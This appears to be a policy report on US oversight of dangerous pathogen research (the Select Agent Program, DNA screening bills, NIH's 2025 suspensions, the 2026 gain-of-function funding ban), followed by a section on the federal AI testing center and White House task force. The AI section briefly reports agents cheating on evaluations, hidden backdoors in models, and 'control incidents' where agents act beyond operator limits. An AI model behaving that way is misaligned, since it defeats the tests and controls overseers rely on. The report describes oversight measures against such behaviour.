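The Reedley case is weak evidence of how often private companies make pathogens more dangerous. The committee found that the labeled pathogens, apart from Ebola, did not fit a bioweapons program, and it did not establish what research, if any, Zhu's staff had done with them. The case is better evidence that someone can collect pathogens without any federal agency noticing. Zhu's businesses had bought some of their pathogens from established American laboratories. Federal law requires identification to buy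 cold medicines that contain an ingredient used to make methamphetamine, but the committee found no similar requirement for pathogens that are not select agents.

### Where the Select Agent Program stops

If one of the Reedley vials had contained a listed agent, keeping it in an unregistered laboratory would have been illegal regardless of who paid for the work. The program oversees many laboratories that follow the law. According to the Congressional Research Service, in 2020 the program had registered 190 institutions with level 3 laboratories and eight with level 4 laboratories, the highest containment level. These institutions included companies and universities as well as government agencies.

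But the program did not oversee the work in any of the three cases. The horsepox team worked in Canada, Boston University's virus was outside the narrow group of laboratory-made coronaviruses that CDC had listed, and CDC found no label in Reedley that named a select agent. CDC can add organisms to the list, but each addition also affects hospitals and companies that need to handle the organism for other reasons.

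This problem is worst during an outbreak, as CDC found with SARS-CoV-2. Emergency exemptions are limited to 30 days, with one extension of up to 30 more, but COVID-19 had already lasted more than two years when GAO published its audit.

CDC therefore has to decide early in an outbreak whether to list a new pathogen, knowing that the full rules could apply to clinics and vaccine developers two months later. The time limit discourages CDC from regulating a new pathogen just when many laboratories want to study it.

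Limiting emergency exemptions makes sense, because a temporary exemption could otherwise become permanent. But Congress could grant the broader authority CDC sought in 2023 and still limit each exemption to the length of the emergency and to testing, treatment and vaccine work.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The government can also try to control the materials that people need to make a pathogen. Many scientists order DNA from commercial suppliers, as Evans's team did for horsepox. A supplier that screens its orders compares the requested sequence with a list of sequences of concern, such as those from dangerous viruses, and verifies who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to buy. If something looks wrong, the supplier can ask questions or refuse the order. It can check a private company's order in the same way as a university's, so screening can reach research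 that no federal agency funds.

In 2024 OSTP issued a framework for this kind of screening. It had no legal authority to order every supplier to screen, so it again relied on funding conditions. Researchers who received federal money were supposed to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers that wanted their business had a reason to comply, and if they screened all their orders, private customers were checked too. But a supplier could give up its federally funded customers, and a private buyer could still buy from a supplier that did not screen.

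Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar have proposed putting the duty on suppliers. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA to people in the United States. It would also cover companies that sell machines for making DNA, since someone with such a machine could make DNA without ordering it. Federally funded buyers would still have to use compliant suppliers.

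When each supplier screens orders separately, a buyer could divide a suspicious order among several companies so that none of them sees enough to recognize it. The bill's rules would therefore also include a way for suppliers to compare information about suspicious orders while protecting customers' privacy. Commerce would audit suppliers and secretly test them at random intervals. The government could sue violators for damages of up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organization. To limit the burden, suppliers could offer faster review to established institutions and skip customer checks for clearly harmless products.

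Cotton introduced the bill on January 29, 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. It competes with two other bills described in an opinion piece from AEI, a Washington think tank. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act would require screening, and a narrower bill would have a federal agency develop technical standards for screening. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), which supports the Cotton–Klobuchar bill, says that many leading American firms already follow the standards it would set. If so, the law would cost those firms little, and most of its benefit would come from suppliers that do not yet screen. Some of those may be abroad, where American penalties are harder to enforce.

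Screening would probably not have prevented any of the three cases. Evans worked at a recognized university and stated a medical purpose, so his team might well have passed a customer check even if a supplier had noticed the resemblance to smallpox. Boston University was also a legitimate customer. The Reedley operators bought existing pathogens, which DNA screening does not cover. Screening is most useful against a buyer who cannot explain an order, and it cannot replace a review of whether a qualified scientist's experiment is worth its risks.

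### GAO's call for one body to assess every laboratory

In 2009, GAO recommended that one entity assess all high-containment laboratories, after finding that their number had grown across federal, state, academic and private institutions. When GAO asked about the recommendation in September 2022, National Security Council staff had no position to share. In 2023, GAO argued that such an assessment would help HHS judge the risks of privately funded research and decide whether the department needed more power. The recommendation was still open in December 2025.

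Agencies have acted on most of GAO's other recommendations. CDC, for example, made the changes to the Select Agent Program that GAO recommended in 2017. Of GAO's 58 recommendations from the past decade, nine are still open. GAO traces those nine to reports from 2016, 2020 and 2023, so the count appears to leave out the 2009 recommendation.

One likely reason for the difference is that CDC could improve a program it already ran, while the 2009 recommendation required the White House to assign one body to look across many agencies and private owners. This cannot be the only reason, because HHS also failed to clarify its own referral rule or tell the public more about its reviews. But it fits the history of private research, for which no agency has overall responsibility.

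GAO's proposed entity would assess laboratories without regulating them, and it could have missed Reedley. An assessment that starts from registered laboratories will not find one that never registered, and a warehouse full of freezers might not count as a high-containment laboratory. To find such places, the entity would need other information, such as suppliers' sales records, or a law requiring private laboratories to report themselves. The entity could still have given the White House an estimate of how much pathogen research is done without federal money, which officials could not provide in 2022.

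Several proposals in Congress would do part of what GAO wanted. One bill prompted by Reedley, the Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act, would require regular evaluations of high-containment laboratories and create a federal team to respond when someone finds a suspicious one. Howell supports the bill and also suggests either giving HHS oversight of private research or creating a separate biosafety agency modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

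The Cotton–Klobuchar bill would give OSTP 90 days to assess all federal biosafety and biosecurity powers and plan improvements. OSTP would then have to tell Congress which powers, if any, belong in a single body and whether that body would have to be created. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) welcomed the assessment because the country still lacks clear and accountable oversight of biological risks. However, the assessment would not require anyone to count the laboratories.

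## The 2024 policy, its replacement and the 2026 funding ban

In May 2024 the White House's OSTP issued a single policy to replace both the DURC rules and the 2017 rules on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, in an attempt to repair the system that GAO and the NSABB had criticized. President Trump ordered a replacement the day before the policy was due to start, and it never took effect. NIH suspended dozens of projects, and researchers then waited more than 14 months for the new rules, which banned federal funding for the work the government considers most dangerous.

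### One policy for two kinds of research

Under the older rules, a university checked a flu experiment against the DURC policies' list of agents, while NIAID decided separately whether the 2017 framework covered it. The 2024 policy created a single oversight and review process for both categories of research, according to the Congressional Research Service. The policy also renamed the pandemic category "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential".

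The 2024 policy would have required special review for more experiments. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* article reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, traces the change to COVID-19 and to concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan. The final rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that research on extinct pathogens, which scientists can rebuild from their genetic sequences, would have faced the closest scrutiny.

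People who had wanted stricter rules welcomed the policy. Marc Lipsitch gave it an A minus for being clearer and more specific than the old guidance, though he was disappointed that the government would not tell the public more about risky research. He, Thomas Inglesby and others wrote a *New York Times* essay, summarized by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, that called the policy the clearest set of rules in the world for this kind of science. Their main complaints were that it covered only federally funded research, which they wanted Congress to change, and that the government still needed rules for computational tools, including AI, that make it easier to design toxins and microbes.

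### The workshop in Reno

The people who would have to apply the policy were less satisfied. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers from universities, medical institutes and federal laboratories. Participants supported the policy's goals, but many could not tell which experiments it covered.

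Some of the trouble came from ordinary words in the policy. Participants asked what "reasonably" meant and how directly someone had to be able to misuse a result. One objected that epidemiologists already use "highly transmissible" in a technical sense, which the policy's drafters seemed not to know. Another pointed out that the policy covered changes to a microbe's host range, which university scientists make "all the time" in organisms that need only moderate containment. Reviewing every such project with *E. coli* would be a lot of work. One suggestion was to borrow the graded scale that intelligence analysts use, so that a reviewer could assign low, medium or high confidence to a dangerous outcome.

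Participants also did not know what they would have to do after identifying a project. The policy called for a risk mitigation plan, but they could not tell whether that meant abandoning the experiment, switching to another organism or restricting who could read the results. The policy also allowed agencies to inspect laboratories without specifying who would do it, how often, or what they would look for. One participant had asked the White House for guidance it had promised on a related policy about screening synthetic DNA. The participant said the White House replied that no guidance was coming and asked to hear what institutions decided to do.

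Several participants wanted a list of agents, but they recognized that scientists would then treat anything not on the list as acceptable. Others thought their colleagues spent too much time parsing the policy's wording when its purpose was plain. Many asked for case studies of real experiments that explained what had worried the government about each one.

The researchers chose the participants by invitation and reported what they said without counting how many agreed, so the study shows what kinds of confusion existed but not how common each was. NIH also issued instructions for implementing the policy before it was due to start, which may have answered some of the questions.

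### The order of May 2025

Universities had prepared to follow the policy from May 6, 2025. On May 5, the president signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It gave OSTP 120 days, until September 2, to revise or replace the policy. Until then, agencies were to suspend federally funded DGOF in the United States and end funding for it in China and other countries with inadequate oversight. OSTP also had 180 days to produce a strategy for research done without federal money and propose any laws it needed.

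The order accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight and of funding life-science research in China. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) promised enforcement that would "discourage subjective interpretation" by researchers and alleged that they had used such interpretations to evade oversight.

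But the order's own definition left much to interpretation. Its seven outcomes closely follow the seven effects in the 2012 DURC policy, which covered only 15 agents and toxins and sent research that matched an effect to further review. The order covered any infectious agent or toxin, and research that matched an outcome could be suspended. It also dropped the 2012 list's exception for research that weakened immunity to a pathogen for a clinical or agricultural reason. Almost the only limit left was that the research could have "significant societal consequences", a phrase the order did not define.

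The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted that month that some researchers welcomed the prospect of tighter rules but called the wording vague and too broad. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reached a similar verdict. Its *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* found promising steps against misuse but also a threat to research that protects Americans.

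NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy on May 7 and stopped accepting new proposals for DGOF. As of May 9, no other federal agency had told its grantees what to do, according to the Congressional Research Service. In January 2026, GAO still listed the older DURC policies and the 2017 guidance among the federal rules for this research.

### The projects NIH stopped

In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) suspended support for projects "meeting the definition" of DGOF, including work in NIH's own laboratories. Grantees had 12 days to review their research for anything the agency had missed. NIH refused to consider requests for exceptions, although the executive order had allowed for them and officials had exempted some urgent studies during the 2014 pause.

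By late July, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research, according to Treatment Action Group (2025). The activist group campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and HIV and opposed the suspensions. According to a later *Science* report, available in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), 40 projects were still paused in the summer of 2026, about half of them on tuberculosis. Some of the others studied the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly.

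The total could have been much higher, because Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension in a letter to the White House. The 2026 figure suggests that NIH did not suspend most of them.

The tuberculosis grants became the main dispute. Treatment Action Group found that NIH had flagged 12 of them under the outcome that covers resistance to useful drugs. Most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium survive antibiotics or evade the immune system, and some aimed to weaken the bacterium. In a letter to NIH on behalf of 40 organizations (ASM, 2025), the American Society for Microbiology wrote that laboratories had safely used some of the halted methods for more than 40 years. It added that the order also affected Agriculture Department grantees, and that agencies reportedly disagreed about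 what the order meant.

Scientists do not usually regard tuberculosis as a likely source of a sudden, dangerous outbreak, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. The second reason is weaker when an experiment makes the bacterium resistant to antibiotics. But drug-resistant tuberculosis already exists in nature, and an experiment that reproduces a known form of resistance adds less danger than one that creates a new form. Tuberculosis also kills more than a million people a year, so the harm from stopping the research is easier to see than the harm from stopping work on a virus that has never spread among people.

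NIH's experts had apparently made such distinctions. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that Memoli overruled agency reviewers and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that they had judged safe. In a post reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said it had asked NIAID for every project that could fall under the definition, and that staff had "inappropriately" shortened the list by deciding which ones actually did. According to the post, Memoli then ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

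The two accounts agree on what happened but differ over whether staff should have used their judgment. NIH's June notice supports the staff, because suspending the projects that meet a definition requires deciding which ones meet it. NIH's position makes more sense if the suspension was a brief precaution, with the agency stopping every doubtful project and then sorting them quickly. But the suspension was to last at least until OSTP finished the new policy, and OSTP missed its deadline.

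Opponents of gain-of-function research were frustrated too. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist, had reviewed drafts of the policy as an NIH contractor until the agency let him go in August. He told Reason (2025) that the White House had no practical reason for being late. OSTP approved the policy on July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. By then, the tuberculosis researchers had waited over a year for a decision on their projects.

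### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government policy bars federal funding for DGOF. A project falls into that category if it aims for, produces or runs a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, and if it could also do serious harm to society. The outcomes are:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
- disrupting a protective immune response or the effectiveness of a vaccine
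- making the agent resist useful drugs or other interventions, or helping it evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or rebuilding an eradicated or extinct agent

Mirror organisms are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that make up natural life. In theory they could threaten all living things, though some scientists think it is too early for a ban. The last outcome would cover work such as rebuilding the 1918 flu virus. A team led by an NIH scientist did this in 2012, according to 虎嗅网.

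"Biological agent" here includes any microorganism or infectious material, or any component of one, that can harm a living thing, spoil food or water, or damage equipment. The government describes this as a move from listing agents to assessing risk. The wider definition closes the gap that had left coronaviruses outside the DURC policies, and researchers can no longer argue that a bat virus needs no review because nobody has shown that it infects people. But the definition also covers agents used in routine experiments, so the policy now relies on the phrase about consequences for society to distinguish those experiments from dangerous ones.

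The policy defines that phrase mostly by example, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or large trade losses in agriculture. An experiment that makes tuberculosis bacteria resistant to a common drug clearly produces one of the seven outcomes. Whether the project is banned or ordinary then depends on whether a slow-spreading disease could cause such a surge, which is a matter of opinion.

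"Potential DGOF" is a category between banned and ordinary research. It covers research that could produce one of the outcomes and have serious consequences, and agencies may fund it after a special review. Under the policy, an experiment has the potential for an outcome if experts would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". This partly addresses GAO's complaint about "reasonably anticipated" in the 2017 framework. An experiment with a one-in-five chance of producing a pandemic virus would now need review, whereas a funder could have excused it under the old wording. But the experiment might instead be banned, because one in five could be a "substantial risk" and the policy does not define "substantial".

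Other passages are hard to reconcile. The policy states that some research should not take place "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition of DGOF calls for reviewers to weigh the benefits of work that contributes to vaccines and treatments. The policy also defines a risk mitigation plan, as the Reno participants had wanted. The plan consists of changes to the experiment that ensure no DGOF takes place, plus safeguards such as cybersecurity and restricted access. The policy says such a plan is not a way to allow potential DGOF, but elsewhere it permits potential DGOF after review and requires a plan for it.

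### How a proposal moves through the system

The researcher now makes the first decision and must attest in writing whether a proposal meets either definition. A university official certifies that the application is truthful. If the proposal may meet either definition, the researcher and a local committee of at least five qualified people, none with a conflict of interest, write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The funding agency checks the attestations and looks for research that the university should have flagged. If the agency wants to fund a flagged project, the university prepares a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan.

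Those documents go to a single review body that serves every federal funder. Its members come from fields including microbiology, medicine, ethics, law enforcement and national security. It should normally make a recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 days for urgent work during a declared emergency or work critical to national security. The funding agency then decides.

| | 2017 framework at HHS | 2026 policy |
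|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Potential pandemic pathogens, once enhanced | Any harmful biological agent |
| Who identifies the research | Funding agency | Researcher, then university, then funding agency |
| Check on research nobody flagged | No routine check | Random audits of up to 25% of negative attestations a year |
| Reviewers | HHS group with undisclosed members | One body for all funders, with named members |
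| Power of the reviewers | Recommend | Recommend |
| Final decision | Funding agency | Funding agency |

The audits could be the most useful change. If the new body re-examines a random sample of the cases in which researchers answered no, it can estimate how often they are wrong. But the policy permits these audits without requiring them and caps them at 25 percent, so the body could audit almost nothing and still comply. Even at the maximum, a wrong answer would have a three-in-four chance of going unexamined.

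Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, was only partly right when he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be able to grade their own work. An agency can't approve potential DGOF research without sending it to outside reviewers, who must publish an annual report on their recommendations. But the funding agencies set up the review body, and the policy doesn't require them to follow its advice. An agency that ignored a warning would mainly risk embarrassment, or trouble with the White House, which receives its own annual reports on the reviewed projects.

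If a funded project unexpectedly turns into DGOF, the researcher must stop at once and notify the university and the funder within 24 hours. The fixed deadline is a clear improvement, because EcoHealth and NIH had argued for years about a duty to report "immediately" that NIH never explained.

The penalties apply to lying on the form and can also apply to a scientist who fails to recognize and report an unexpected result. They include losing current funds and up to five years without new federal life-science money. An agency may treat one researcher's violation as the university's. Since a university could lose far more by missing a dangerous project than the few months it loses to review when it flags a harmless one, cautious administrators have good reason to flag too much or to discourage the research altogether.

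### Private money and work done on computers

The policy covers privately funded research at universities and companies that take federal life-science money, but mostly by requiring them to report it. They must evaluate all their life-science projects against the definitions and, once a year, report any privately funded DGOF or potential DGOF to their main federal funder. Agencies treat the information as confidential business information where appropriate. The policy "strongly encouraged" these institutions to adopt plans for stopping privately funded DGOF but did not require them to. Boston University would have had to disclose its self-funded coronavirus experiments if they met either definition, but it could still have carried them out.

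An institution that takes no federal money does not even have to report. In the footnote acknowledging the need for new legislation, the policy leaves private research to a working group that will "explore" regulations, laws and other measures. The executive order had required both a strategy and a legislative proposal by about November 1, 2025. Nearly nine months after that date, the policy still called only for officials to explore the options.

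The ban doesn't cover research done purely on computers (*in silico* research) unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. A scientist may write software that designs new biological agents, or use it to design one. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent in a laboratory and the result would be DGOF or potential DGOF.

Limiting the policy to laboratory work makes practical sense because a design may not work, and a broader rule could have covered much of modern biology, including vaccine design. But the policy itself counts harmful information among the possible consequences of research, and people who will never apply for an American grant can copy a design file. The exemption for designs therefore depends on later controls, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. In the United States, that screening also rests largely on funding conditions.

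### The case for the ban and the objections to it

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The government argues that some experiments could do so much harm that no likely benefit could justify them, so officials should refuse to fund them. GAO's 2026 review gives this argument some support, since it found broad consensus about the dangers of the research but not about its direct benefits. A ban also spares reviewers from comparing risks with benefits, which nobody had found a reliable way to do since the 2014 pause.

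Microbiologists replied that the ban covers much more than those experiments. In ASM (2026), the American Society for Microbiology supported strong oversight but warned that the policy's broad categories could impede the response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to "detect, prevent, and treat illness." Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, accused the government of trying to discourage infectious disease research in general. She also pointed out that scientists often run an experiment because they can't predict the result, a problem that no definition can remove.

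Felicia Goodrum, a virologist, told PolitiFact that the necessary safeguards already existed and that "no science in the U.S. is conducted without this sort of oversight". Her claim is too strong, because a private laboratory with no federal grants and no listed agents may face no federal review. The society's objection about breadth is better supported, because NIH had already used a nearly identical list of outcomes to suspend tuberculosis grants that its own experts had reportedly cleared.

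Lipsitch's criticism is harder for the government to dismiss, since he had argued for tighter control for more than a decade. He gave the 2024 policy an A minus, but said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the ways officials could apply its replacement "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Both could happen at once, because the text can be defensibly read either way. One university might decide that altering a bird flu virus has no substantial risk of making it spread between mammals, and attest that the project needs no review. Another might abandon a study of drug resistance in a common bacterium because its lawyers fear a five-year penalty.

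The blog post *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026) describes a review by Gene Godbold and colleagues of roughly 20,000 papers that use the phrase "gain of function" in their title or summary. They found that only 15 described experiments that met the federal criteria for the dangerous kind. The review can't show how many projects the ban should cover, because it counts papers rather than grants and because most of the dangerous research does not use the phrase. But it suggests that a strict reading of the ban would affect few scientists, and that a keyword search would be a poor way to find them.

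### Implementation by December 2026

Much therefore depends on the instructions that agencies write for their grantees. The policy gives conflicting deadlines for these instructions, 180 days in its introduction and 120 days in its implementation section. NIH adopted the shorter deadline, which fell in mid-November 2026. The review body was due in October.

As of early December, news outlets do not appear to have reported NIH's final instructions or the names of the review body's members, though an agency notice can easily go unreported. NIH published its draft biosafety policy in August, but that policy would replace its older guidelines on genetically altered material and does not explain how to apply the ban. If agencies use the longer deadline, they have until mid-January 2027.

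The delay matters most to the scientists whose projects NIH stopped in 2025. NIH has promised to lift the suspension and process the flagged projects under the new rules once agencies have issued their instructions and the review body exists. Until then, the projects remain suspended whether or not they are dangerous. After that, a tuberculosis project that turns out to be harmless could resume, and one that meets the definition of DGOF would permanently lose its federal funding.

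## The federal AI testing centre and the White House task force

The US government divides its work on AI safety among even more bodies than its work on pathogens. As of December 2026, the two most important are a small testing center in the Commerce Department, which examines new models if their developers agree, and a White House task force, which coordinates the departments and presses companies to regulate themselves. No act of Congress appears to have created either, and neither is known to have the power to order a company to change, delay or withdraw a model.

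The testing center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence in general, so the name does not limit the center to systems that outperform people.

### Who does what

CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes the center as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. CAISSI signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also tests foreign models, including for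 hidden backdoors.

According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, an executive order of June 2, 2026, gave the lead on classified testing to three other agencies: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They had 60 days to design a classified test of AI models and a voluntary program for pre-release access, and they had to consult Commerce, among other offices. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the test measures advanced cyber capabilities, and the NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

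In practice, Commerce seems to have kept a larger role than the order gave it. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that Commerce managed the voluntary reviews and that top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had gone through them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had expected something like this because the center already had agreements with developers and experience testing their models.

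The same order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. As AI models find more of them, the clearinghouse is supposed to keep companies and agencies from duplicating each other's searches, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which to fix first.

The defense and intelligence agencies also have to manage their own use of AI. The White House's June fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), directs them to adopt AI faster while ensuring that the systems they field are robust and controllable. The Energy Department contributes its national laboratories' scientists and computers. It leads the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up research with AI, which NIST joined in August (NIST, 2026). CAISSI also works with the department on evaluation methods.

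In November, the Justice Department created a Super Intelligence Task Force, which is separate from the similarly named White House group. Bonk (2026), in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, reports that its job is to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad."

| Body | Main AI safety task | Expertise | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
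| CAISSI | Unclassified testing of models under voluntary agreements | AI evaluation, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks | NIST's director; reportedly also, informally, a White House office |
| Rest of the Commerce Department | Technical standards and testbeds at NIST; export controls | Measurement, trade | Commerce secretary |
| NSA | Classified cyber benchmarks; deciding which models they cover | Codebreaking, cyber operations | Defense secretary; also one of the agencies the intelligence director coordinates |
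| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Coordinating the intelligence agencies; its director chairs the White House task force | Intelligence analysis | President |
| Defense Department | Safe military use; a reporting system for AI incidents | Military technology | President |
| CISA | Helping to design pre-release access; guidance on incidents | Defense of civilian networks | Homeland security secretary |
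| Treasury | Helping to design pre-release access; clearinghouse for software flaws | Financial system | President |
| Energy Department | Helping CAISSI to develop evaluations | National laboratories, nuclear science | President |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Policing unfair or deceptive business practices | Investigations and litigation | Its commissioners, whom the president appoints |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Advice on AI policy; reportedly, joint supervision of some CAISSI officials | Science policy | President |
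| Office of the National Cyber Director | Cyber policy; reportedly, joint supervision of the same officials | Cybersecurity policy | President |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinating all of the above; a report on risks and federal responsibilities | That of its members' agencies | President |

This division of work is older than the current administration. President Biden's main directive on the subject, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), went to the heads of the Treasury, Defense, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others.

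### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The testing center began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023 at an international summit in Britain. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a reference page, reports that the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, took office in February 2024 and that the institute started with a budget of $10 million. By the end of that year, more than 280 organizations had joined its research consortium.

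In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), removing the word "safety". It became CAISSI in the fall of 2026. The center still looks for some of the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but it also has to promote American industry. Its official tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and ensuring US dominance of international standards. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center, with the spread of AI through the economy first and secure deployment fourth.

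No statute appears to establish the center, and its official page cites none. The main law on federal AI research, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (House Science Committee, 2026), took effect in January 2021, almost three years before the institute existed. NIST can run a testing center under its general powers, and Congress can pay for one through NIST's budget. But an administration can also rename such a center, give it new tasks or close it without a change in the law. Even the NSABB has firmer legal protection, because the law requires HHS to maintain it.

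### Agreements and publications

The center has access to unreleased models because companies grant it. By June 2026 it had announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for joint research and for testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directions. The companies did not have to sign, and a later secretary could want different terms.

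Other agreements bring in outside help or put the tests to new uses. NIST lists a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit, and an arrangement to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI products. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, the first test from its partnership with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains that the test should help agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry. Scale brings skills that a small center might lack, but it also sells data and testing services to AI developers, so the government has to check that Scale's tests don't favor its customers.

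The center's published evaluations from 2026 include two of Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, so the center could test them without an agreement with their developers. The center has also written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations by finding shortcuts to a passing score, which can make its own test results misleading.

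The center's most detailed recent guidance concerns AI systems that act outside their instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. An agent that breaks into another company's computers during a test would qualify. If a hacker had tricked the agent into the break-in, it would not primarily be a control incident under the guidance, because the agent was following someone's instructions.

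The October document recommends ten voluntary practices, from preparation to reporting. It says developers should limit what agents can access, monitor them, build ways to shut them down quickly, and work with independent auditors. After an incident, developers should preserve evidence, fix the containment before letting the agent resume work, and notify the government. The guidance also covers near misses, meaning events that could easily have become incidents. In 2016, the NSABB asked for the same kind of information about laboratories.

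NIST held a workshop on the same subject in May, with more than 400 participants. It announced the resulting report in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The report did not settle how developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users should divide responsibility for an incident, leaving that for future work.

### The Associated Press account

On November 8, 2026, the Associated Press reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It also reported that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), attributes this last claim to two former government officials who knew about the discussions and spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions.

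The AP described the center as a "tiny" organization with unstable leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been its acting director. The center receives $10 million a year, the same as its initial budget in 2024 and about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

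Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarized an October 12 article in The Information, which said that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official said that the move was due to coordination problems with Commerce and that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI.

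The two accounts broadly agree, but one describes a planned transfer and the other an informal request. The difference would matter if the White House and Commerce disagreed about a test result. A formal transfer would make clear who had the final say. Under an informal arrangement, Commerce would remain officially responsible while its staff might take direction from someone else, and Congress would have trouble finding out who made a decision.

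The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center. In a statement, it said Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report on AI risks and would ensure continued American leadership. The statement neither confirmed nor disputed the account of the reporting line.

The center still publishes guidance, but it appears to have stopped publishing results for particular models. The October guidance came out three weeks before the AP story, and by early December the center was asking for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using an AI model. Comments are due by February 22, 2027. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and by August members of Congress were asking why the center no longer published reports on how safely AI systems performed, so the change probably came during the summer. The AP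 did not find out the reason for the change.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. He said its purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that he had not said what powers the task force would have.

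Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the White House task force. Its other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman; Scott Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, among the members. The task force must produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities, in which it must also determine what the federal government is responsible for.

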